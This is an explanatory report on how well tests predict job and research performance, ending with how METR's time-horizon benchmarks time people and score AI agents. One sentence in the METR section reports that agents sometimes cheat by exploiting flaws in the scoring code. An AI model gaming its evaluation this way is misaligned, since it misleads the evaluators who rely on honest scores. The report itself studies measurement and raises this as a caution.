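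The 2022 re-analysis lowered the estimates for most hiring methods and changed their ranking. The table shows the five methods that the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology lists as the strongest predictors in the new ranking. Biodata are scored answers about a person's background and experience. "Empirically keyed" means that researchers based the scoring on which answers went with good performance in earlier data. The last column shows the range that should contain the true validity in 80% of settings.

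| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |

Sackett and colleagues see this ranking as support for samples over signs, in Wernimont and Campbell's terms, because the top methods are those employers tailor to a particular job. The averages tend to fit this view, but the ranges overlap so much that the ranking is a weak guide to any single hiring decision. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, have the highest average, but the low end of the range is slightly higher for work samples. An employer who mainly wants to avoid a useless test might reasonably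 choose the work sample.

Some of the estimates also rest on old or thin evidence. *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (2025) reports that most of the evidence on those tests came from one very brief meta-analysis published more than 30 years earlier. For cognitive ability, the data behind the 1998 figure were at least 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that an early version of this work included too many studies designed to make new tests look better than ability tests. Sackett's group then compared studies that had found an advantage for the new test with studies that had found none or had not looked for one, and the validity of the ability tests did not differ.

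Practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that they were relieved to see the lower estimates, because they had never managed to match the old ones in their own companies. This is anecdotal, but we would expect it if the old estimates were too high.

### What a correlation of 0.33 means

A common way to interpret a correlation is to square it. At 0.33, test scores account for about 11% of the variation in job performance, compared with 29% at 0.54. The 11% figure makes the test seem much less useful than it is, because an employer needs to choose between people, not explain variation.

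Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution (the usual bell curve extended to two variables), then the difference between the two applicants' scores and the difference between their performances also have correlation *r*. The employer has chosen the better worker if both differences have the same sign. The probability of this is

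1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. It comes to 61% at 0.33 and 68% at 0.54, while tossing a coin would give 50%. The table adds the ends of the 80% range for work samples, and shows how often a very high scorer would disappoint.

| Validity | Variation accounted for | Higher scorer is the better worker | Top-tenth scorers who are below average at the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 4% | 57% | 35% |
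| 0.33 | 11% | 61% | 27% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 65% | 19% |
| 0.54 | 29% | 68% | 14% |

With a correlation of 0.33, more than a quarter of the applicants who do extremely well on the test would be worse at the job than the average applicant. Under the old estimate, about one in seven would be.

A weak test can still be valuable to an employer who hires many people. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the average gain in output per person hired by multiplying the test's validity by the standard deviation of output and by the average score of those hired (in standard deviations above the applicants' mean). In skilled work, the standard deviation of output is about 32% of the average. A firm that hires the better-scoring half of its applicants would gain about 8% in output over hiring at random if the validity is 0.33, and about 14% if it is 0.54. If it hires only the top tenth, the gains are about 19% and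 30%. These gains are averages and provide little assurance about any one person.

Employers can also combine methods, since one method can supply much of the information that another misses. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six common predictors together, not including work samples, have a validity of 0.61, down only slightly from 0.66 under the old estimates. By the same formula, a combination with that validity would identify the better of two applicants about 71% of the time.

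### The overlap with cognitive ability

Someone might do well on a work sample because they are good at the job or because they are quick to work things out in general. Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 between work samples and tests of cognitive ability. Range restriction probably lowers this figure, and military studies that corrected for it suggest a value closer to 0.48. Schmidt and Hunter used 0.38 for the same correlation.

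The overlap determines how much an employer gains by using both tests. If their validities are *r*₁ and *r*₂ and they correlate at *r*₁₂, the best weighted combination has a validity *R* given by

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

With Schmidt and Hunter's figures, an ability test and a work sample together have a validity (*R*) of 0.63, which is 0.12 higher than the ability test alone. Roth and colleagues put the gain at only 0.06. With the 2022 validities and a correlation of 0.32 between the two tests, *R* is 0.39, a gain of 0.08. If the true validity of ability tests is now 0.22, *R* is 0.35, and an employer who already uses a work sample would gain only 0.02 by adding an ability test.

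Noise in work samples and general ability tests lowers the correlation between them, so the underlying skills are more closely related than the correlation of 0.32 suggests. General ability may therefore explain much of the stable skill that a work sample measures. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since using both tests improves predictions of job performance.

### Which jobs and people the studies covered

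Schmidt and Hunter say employers often use work samples to hire skilled workers such as welders, machinists and carpenters. The tests suit people who already know the job, so they are of little use for choosing trainees. Roth and colleagues found little difference between military and civilian workers in how well the tests predicted job performance, although Hunter had earlier reported corrected correlations of 0.27 for military samples and 0.42 for civilian ones.

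Only one of the correlations that Roth and colleagues analysed came from job applicants. The rest came from people already in the job, which creates problems beyond range restriction. Employees' scores may partly reflect experience, as Asher and Sciarrino feared. A concurrent study cannot show whether predictions fade with time, as they did for the Navy recruits. Employees with nothing to gain may also not try as hard as applicants.

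Fine (2025) provides some reassurance on the last point. The study gave the same assessment to existing customers and applicants at two financial institutions, nearly 3,000 people at each, and found no significant difference in validity between the two groups, even though some applicants tried to present themselves favourably. But these were customers rather than workers, so the result may not carry over to hiring.

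These studies measured overall job performance, usually with supervisor ratings. Roth and colleagues found that work samples had almost the same raw validity for ratings as for objective measures such as output. Even so, ratings may leave out important parts of performance, as Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue. They observe that cognitive ability predicts skill at aiming and firing a handgun better than it predicts supervisors' overall ratings. Ratings might be a particularly poor measure of research, since it can take years to find out whether a scientist chose a good question.

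There is less evidence on how the length of a test affects its validity. Roth and colleagues tested whether validity depended on the type of criterion, job complexity and several other factors, but they did not test length. The closest equivalent to a very long work sample is a job tryout, in which an employer hires people with little screening and watches them work for six to eight months. Schmidt and Hunter gave tryouts a validity of 0.44, lower than their figure for work samples. They suggest that supervisors dislike dismissing people and gradually lower their standards to avoid it. These figures come from different sets of studies, but they do not support the idea that a longer trial must predict better.

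The evidence on researchers is also very limited. Roth and colleagues sorted jobs into five levels of complexity and gave scientists as an example of the highest, but that doesn't show that any of the studies tested scientists. They found no clear trend in validity across the levels. This gives mild support for applying the validity of 0.33 to research, though a scientist's job differs from a machinist's in other relevant ways besides complexity.

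A more important difference may be how much of the job fits into the test. In the previous section's example, a noisy test of a fifth of the job had a validity of 0.36 if skill at the tested and untested parts correlated at 0.5. But an equally noisy test of 43% of the job would have a validity of 0.33 even if the two skills were unrelated. The hiring studies don't show whether work samples predict performance because the skills are correlated or because the tests cover much of the job. This matters little for welders, since a welding test covers much of what they do, but it could matter a great deal for researchers. If the two skills are unrelated, a test of a fifth of a researcher's job would have a validity of only 0.13, and the higher scorer of two candidates would be the better researcher only 54% of the time.

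## What predicts achievement in studies of scientists

The hiring studies include few if any researchers, but graduate schools select future researchers every year and can later count their papers. Their records give some idea of whether a short test predicts research output. The test is usually the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised exam in quantitative reasoning, verbal reasoning and writing. In Wernimont and Campbell's terms, the GRE is a sign rather than a sample, because it doesn't involve doing research.

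### Admissions tests and doctoral research

*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed 280 students who began a biomedical PhD at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. By July 2016, 50 had at least three first-author papers, 151 had one or two, and 79 had none. These groups did not differ significantly in their scores on any section of the GRE, undergraduate grades or months of research before applying. Faculty members had also interviewed shortlisted applicants, typically in five half-hour sessions each, but among the 142 students with enough recorded scores, the interviewers' ratings did not predict papers either.

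Of the seven predictors Hall and colleagues tested, only ratings from the applicants' recommenders predicted how many first-author papers a student published. Each applicant had three recommenders, typically former research supervisors, who rated the applicant on a scale from "exceptional" to "below average". The 78 students with the best average ratings published a mean of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with 1.13 for the 38 with the worst. The difference is about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. The result (*p* = 0.006) is only just significant after correcting for the number of predictors tested. The ratings did not predict who finished the degree or how quickly.

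A letter writer has usually watched the applicant do research for months, while an interviewer has half an hour of conversation. The letter writer's rating is therefore closer to a long work sample than anything else in the application, and it reflects typical as well as maximum performance.

*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) analysed 495 students at Vanderbilt University and found that the GRE mainly predicted classroom performance. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the quantitative section had first-semester grades 0.29 standard deviations higher, or 0.16 after adjusting for the rest of the application. But GRE scores didn't predict who would graduate, win a grant or publish more first-author papers. Mentors rated 210 of the students after the students had defended their theses.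 Verbal scores predicted the ratings for classwork, writing and keeping up with the literature, but no section predicted the ratings for drive, experimental design or overall productivity as a scientist.

These results cover only admitted students. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* argues that selective programmes have already screened their students for the kind of reasoning the GRE measures, so the studies cannot show how applicants with weak reasoning skills would have done. North Carolina made offers to fewer than one in five applicants, and Vanderbilt's students scored roughly 100 points above the national average on both the quantitative and verbal sections.

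Range restriction is only part of the problem. At Vanderbilt, applicants with low GRE scores had to excel in another part of the application to be competitive, so those who got in were unusually strong in other ways. That would hide any disadvantage that goes with a low score.

This second effect can be much larger than the first. Suppose that test scores correlate 0.30 with later research output among applicants, that the rest of the application predicts output equally well, and that the two are uncorrelated. A programme weights them equally and admits the top fifth of applicants. The narrower spread of test scores would by itself reduce their correlation with output from 0.30 to 0.24. But among admitted students, test scores also correlate −0.64 with the rest of the application, which lowers the correlation between scores and output to 0.09. A study of 280 students would fail to detect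 a correlation that small more often than not.

One way to avoid the problem is to study students who were admitted without regard to their GRE scores. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, did this at a Vanderbilt programme for students from underrepresented groups, whose scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. They found no association between scores and success in the PhD. But the sample was only 28 students, according to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*, and with so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant. According to the same review, Kuncel and colleagues studied 1,753 students and found that GRE scores and undergraduate grades helped to predict publications.

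The GRE's true correlation with research output among applicants could well be above zero. There is better evidence against a strong correlation among admitted students, so their scores probably won't help an admissions committee much in predicting which of them will do the best research.

### A test at thirteen

A much longer study found that a test could predict scientific achievement decades later. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 talented people, most of whom took the SAT, a US university entrance exam, at about 13. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports on 1,586 participants from the top 1% of ability, tracked for more than 25 years. Those with higher maths scores as children were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication as adults. This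 was true among people with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate.

In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared a more extreme group, 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before they were 13, with 586 graduate students from top-ranked US programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful, for instance in getting tenure-track jobs at leading universities. An exam lasting a few hours had identified children who went on to do about as well as students whom the best departments had chosen using far more information.

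Range restriction was no worse in this study than in the GRE studies, even though everyone in it was in the top 1%, because the exam was so difficult. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that the SAT was designed for older students, so it was hard enough to tell very able 13-year-olds apart. On a test for their own age, many of them would have scored near the maximum. The study also chose people by their test scores alone, so those with lower scores didn't need other strengths to get in.

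But the study followed its participants into every kind of career, and the maths score may have partly predicted who would become a scientist. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes 2,409 participants who together had earned 817 patents. Those who had been stronger in maths achieved more in science and technology, while those stronger verbally achieved more in the humanities. Comparing people with the same degree level doesn't remove this effect, because a historian and an engineer may both have doctorates but only the engineer is likely to file a patent. By contrast, everyone in the GRE studies had already chosen biomedical research.

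The outcomes differed too. One patent or publication in 25 years is a low standard for a working scientist, and 72% of the North Carolina students had met a similar one by the time Hall and colleagues counted. The childhood scores may predict who meets that standard much better than they predict who exceeds it most, although the success of the top 0.01% suggests that they are informative at the high end as well. The GRE studies are closer to the situation of an employer choosing between trained researchers, even though selection makes their estimates too low.

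### Luck and the timing of the best paper

Scientists' achievement is hard to predict partly because it is often measured by citations. Most papers receive few citations and a small number receive a great many, so a scientist's measured impact can depend heavily on one or two papers. The timing of those papers is also hard to predict. Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to appear at any point in the sequence of papers they write. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern in its own data on other creative careers. If a scientist will eventually write fifty papers, an employer who reads the first ten has a one in five chance of seeing the most-cited one.

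This randomness applies to the order of a scientist's papers, not to age, so scientists who write most of their papers in their thirties usually write their most-cited paper then too.

Sinatra and colleagues explained the pattern with a simple model. The number of citations *c* that scientist *i* receives for paper *α* is

*c*ᵢ,ₐ = *Q*ᵢ × *p*ₐ

where *Q* is a constant for each scientist and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone in the field. Because luck has the same distribution at every stage, the best paper can come at any point. Because *Q* differs between people, some have consistently higher impact than others. As *Author Impact* (2020) sets out, *Q* can be estimated by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting the field's average for log *p*, and taking the exponential of the result. Someone with three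 papers cited 10, 20 and 80 times has a geometric mean of about 25 citations. If the typical value of *p* in the field is 5, this person's *Q* is about 5.

In the model, *p* is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1, the luckiest paper in a hundred gets about ten times as many citations as the same scientist's median paper.

This limits how well any test could predict citations. If luck accounted for 80% of the variation in log citations between papers and *Q* for the other 20%, a single paper would measure *Q* with a reliability of 0.20, and even a perfect test of *Q* would correlate only 0.45 with the log citations of a scientist's next paper. Over ten papers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.71, and the perfect test would correlate 0.85 with the average, but most PhD students have one or two first-author papers.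 The GRE studies counted papers rather than citations, but those counts are also noisy because they depend on the supervisor, the project and how soon the experiments happen to work.

*Q* may not measure talent. The main evidence that it does is that scientists whose other papers attract more citations also tend to have a more highly cited top paper, which wouldn't happen if every paper's citations were drawn independently from the same distribution. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers another explanation. It builds on an older model in which scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references. A paper that already has citations is more likely to have its reference copied, so a few become famous even if all are equally good. The original model contradicts the findings of Sinatra and colleagues, but a modified version can reproduce them.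 A high *Q* is therefore weak evidence of ability on its own.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) questions a different part of the model, the assumption that *Q* never changes. In its version, a scientist's *Q* can rise for a time, and their best papers cluster in that streak. This is compatible with random timing if the streak can begin at any point in the career. A changing *Q* would make it harder to predict a career from one test, because a test taken before the streak would measure only the lower level.

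### Choosing a problem

None of these tests involves choosing a research question, and there is little direct evidence on how much scientists differ in their skill at this. There is more evidence on what kinds of questions they choose. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. They treated two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same paper, then classified each link by its novelty. A "repeat" link joins two chemicals that earlier papers had already joined, a "new" link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" involves a chemical that is new to the literature.

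| Type | Share of published links, 1983–2008 | Average citations of papers of this type | Success rate needed, relative to repeat projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 85.8% | 8.38 | 100% |
| New | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% |
| Jump | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% |

The shares hardly changed over 25 years, even though opportunities for new work grew. Unexplored links between known chemicals outnumbered explored ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008.

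The last column of the table shows whether risky projects are worthwhile for someone who only wants citations. A jump paper gets about 1.5 times as many citations as a repeat paper, so the two kinds of project earn equal citations on average if a jump project is 65% as likely to result in a paper. If nine in ten repeat projects succeed, for instance, nearly six in ten jump projects would have to succeed. Foster and colleagues think the real success rate is probably lower, in which case repeat projects would earn more citations on average. They can't check this, because projects that failed left no papers to count.

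They suggest that scientists who take the gamble are hoping for a larger reward than the average. Citations vary more for the rarer strategies, and papers by winners of 137 scientific prizes contain more new links and jumps than usual. This fits the idea that great success requires risk, but it doesn't show that taking more risks would help a typical scientist, because the list of prizewinners leaves out researchers who took the same gamble and lost.

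Scientists may still take too few risks for the good of science as a whole. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a companion study in which the same researchers and a colleague tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer. The most efficient strategies became more adventurous as a field matured, whereas research in real fields became more conservative. James Evans, one of the researchers, suggested funding people independently of particular projects so they could spread their risks.

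These categories describe how unusual a question is, but research taste also involves knowing which unusual questions are worth asking. If one chemist made a jump because of a shrewd guess about a new compound, and another made one because nobody else had thought the compound worth studying, their papers would count the same in this analysis.

*How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009) is a practitioner's account by the head of a biology laboratory at the Weizmann Institute. Alon compares problems by how feasible they are and how much new knowledge they would bring. A problem can be crossed off if another is better on both. Choosing among the rest means trading ease against interest, and the right choice depends on the researcher. A new graduate student needs a problem easy enough to bring early success, while someone starting a laboratory may want a grand challenge that will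 divide into many smaller projects.

New members of Alon's laboratory are not allowed to commit to a problem for their first three months, which they spend reading, discussing and planning. The reason given is that a project usually takes years, so a week spent choosing can save months later. An eight-hour test would take up one of the about 65 working days in those three months. Alon also thinks that interest is partly personal, and recommends asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. If so, two good scientists could rank the same list of problems differently, and an examiner would have trouble marking either ranking wrong.

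The essay draws on experience and contains no data on whether the three-month rule leads to better research. It explains why researchers often keep choosing their problem after the work has begun. Alon describes a researcher who sets out from A towards an answer at B, but experiments fail and assumptions collapse until nothing makes sense, a phase he calls "the cloud". There the researcher may notice a more promising problem, C. Persistence then means staying in research long enough to find C, which someone who insisted on reaching B would miss.

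### Carrying on after a setback

Eminent scientists tend to be unusually persevering, but this could mislead in the same way as the prizewinners' risk-taking, because studies of eminent scientists leave out people who persevered without success. A better approach is to find scientists who were alike until some of them had a setback, and follow both groups.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants were worth $1.3 million over five years on average. Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH mostly funds those above a threshold. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures, including previous papers, citations and the reputation of their institution.

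The near-miss group was more likely to leave the NIH system. The share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower than among the narrow winners a year after the decision, and 11.8 points lower in year seven. Yet the near-miss scientists who stayed did better than the winners who stayed. Both groups published about the same number of papers over ten years, but in the first five, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. A similar gap persisted for the next five years. The near-miss group did this with an average of $290,000 less per person in NIH funding over the first five years.

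Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-miss group did better only because rejection had driven out its weaker scientists. They removed people from the winning group until both groups had lost the same share of their members. They chose the winners who had published the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, which raises the success rate of the remaining winners about as much as possible. The near-miss group's odds of a highly cited paper were still 1.17 times as high. Attrition therefore can't account for the whole difference if the two groups were equally good to begin with and anyone who would leave after winning would also leave after losing.

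The study also used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cutoff, who are assumed to be otherwise alike. Some proposals below the cutoff received funding and some above it did not, so the analysis relied on which side each score fell, not on who was funded. A near miss raised average citations per paper by an estimated 34%, though this estimate is quite uncertain (*p* = 0.046). The method accounts for hidden differences that existed before the decision but not for who left afterwards, so Wang and colleagues repeated it with the same winners removed. The effect on the proportion of highly cited papers remained significant, but the effect on the number per person did not.

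The benefit to those who stayed also has to be weighed against the loss of those who left. For example, if 80% of winners and 68% of the near-miss group remained active, the two original groups would produce about the same number of highly cited papers in the first five years. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against putting obstacles in young scientists' way.

It is unclear why the setback helped. The near-miss scientists showed a slight tendency to move into fashionable topics, but neither this nor changes of collaborator, institution or research direction explained their advantage. Greater effort or determination might explain it, but the study measured neither. The study also does not show that the people who left were wrong to do so, since nobody knows what they would have achieved by staying.

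These scientists also had good reason to continue, because reviewers had scored their proposals almost as highly as the winning ones. The comparison therefore offers little guidance on when to give up a project that may be impossible.

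## How task-length benchmarks time people and score AI agents

Researchers who study scientists have to wait years for papers and citations. AI evaluators get results much sooner because each task in a task-length benchmark comes with code that scores the agent's work. METR can measure a new model's time horizon in as little as a week or two. It fits a curve that relates how often the agent succeeds at each task to how long the task takes a person.

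### Choosing tasks and timing people

METR looks for self-contained, clearly specified tasks, so that a person or an agent can attempt them without knowing anything else about the project. Kwa and colleagues describe the original suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps in a software developer's work and take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a program that does it. The remaining seven are the eight-hour machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench.

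The baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the other tasks.

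METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean is a sensible choice because people's times tend to differ by multiples, and with it, someone who takes twice as long as usual cancels out someone who takes half as long.

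METR has no usable time for a task if nobody attempted it or nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the task lengths in Time Horizon 1.1, a later version of the suite, are such estimates. Estimates are much more common among long tasks. When METR announced that version, it had baseliners' times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A claim about how an agent does on eight-hour tasks therefore depends largely on estimates of how long the tasks would take a person.

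### Running the agents

To make an agent, METR combines a model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages how it uses them. METR picks a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent several times on every task in the main suite. Kwa and colleagues did about eight runs per task. METR's later procedure uses six runs per task, or roughly 1,000 in all, and limits the time and the amount of text the model can process in each run.

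METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Where an HCAST task has a numerical score, the pass mark is the target that the baseliners were trying to reach. Each agent then has a success rate on each task, such as five out of six.

The scaffold makes some difference to these rates. When METR changed its evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old version. The time horizon for o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, a small difference compared with the uncertainty from having few tasks.

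As with GPT-5, repeated runs on the same task generally add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, an agent's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they actually did so in 83%. Their statistical model therefore gives less weight to repeated runs.

A pass or fail score also doesn't show why an agent failed. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because o1 had solved more of the easy tasks and so failed on harder ones. Still, it suggests that models learned to change their approach before they learned to keep going,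 and the persistence needed for research involves both.

Agents sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code, which can make a score hard to interpret.

### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. The formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length for a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, as it should be. Statisticians call this a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*, so what matters is the ratio between two task lengths and not the difference in hours. Going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten to twenty.

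For each agent, METR finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Some tasks are close variants, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 variants therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To measure uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and runs from its data and refits the curve to each sample.

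For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, close to what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so (*t*/*h*)ᵇ equals 1/4. Since *t*/*h* is 1.2/12, or 0.1, *b* is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.60. Doubling a task's length then divides the odds of success by about 1.5.

For an eight-hour task, (8/12)ᵇ is 0.78, so predicted success is 1/1.78, or about 56%. For a 40-hour task, which would take a person a full working week, (40/12)ᵇ is 2.06 and predicted success is about 33%. The 40-hour figure is an extrapolation, because no task in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite takes a person more than 30 hours.

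The agent's results on very short tasks also affect the prediction, which is harder to defend. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The logistic formula gives such failures a very low probability for a strong agent, and the only way to raise that probability is to flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve predicts more failures on easy tasks and more successes on very long ones.

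In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR showed how large this effect can be. It counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, then refitted the curve. Although this made the agent's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. The table shows the formula applied to both sets of results, with the new 80% horizon rounded to 2 hours.

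| Task length for a person | Predicted success, original fit | Predicted success if the agent had passed every short task |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% | 86% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 20% |

The prediction for eight-hour tasks barely changes, because the suite includes some tasks of about that length, which constrain the curve. The prediction for 40-hour tasks falls by more than a third because of changes to tasks that take a few minutes. Getting better at trivial tasks doesn't make an agent worse at a week's work, so the 33% figure is mostly a product of the formula.

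Very high success rates have a similar problem. With the original fit, the agent would have a 99% time horizon of about 21 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. This is a limitation for anyone considering letting an agent work unsupervised, since they often care more about the tasks it will almost never get wrong than about those it completes half the time.

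### The trend up to November 2026

METR plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date and finds that the horizon has doubled at roughly regular intervals. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years.

METR's first published results, in March 2025, showed the 50% time horizon doubling about every seven months. The version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues that includes o3 puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

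By early 2026, METR had moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how this changed the estimated doubling time, and its last column converts the newer estimates into growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
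|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row matches partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the new suite, mainly because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. On either suite, recent progress is faster than the long-run average.

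Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The figures below are in human time, and the first four come from METR's announcement of the new suite.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
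| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR employee. It is wide because the agent could already do most of the tasks, which left few failures to help locate the curve. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally but does take the direction seriously. In mid-January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at around 12, and Cotra thought those forecasts looked much too conservative.

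In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Better models could still get higher numbers, but the suite was no longer a good measure of how much better they were.

Kinniment and colleagues responded to this problem with longer tasks in METR's update of November 20, 2026. Models did worse on some new tasks that call for judgment, but progress on the time-horizon tasks continued. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by *The Information* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

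A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. This is between the two faster rates in the earlier table, so the recent trend seems to be continuing rather than accelerating. It also fits the results for individual models. An agent with a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 that improved at this rate would reach 40 hours in about six months. Some news coverage has made the comparison harder to follow. Newsroom America, for example, says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the Time Horizon 1.1 estimate for models released since 2023.

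With the longer tasks, a claim about a week's work no longer has to rely entirely on extrapolation. However, long tasks are expensive to time, and half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original suite had already failed. The update's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" as well as improving rapidly.

### Which tasks are in the suite

METR's March 2026 note compares several ways of analysing the same data and concludes that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, so the results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at each length. This alone can often make a horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Shavelson and colleagues found the same problem in tests of schoolchildren and riflemen.

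A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's 50% horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so anyone can read those tasks and their solutions. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

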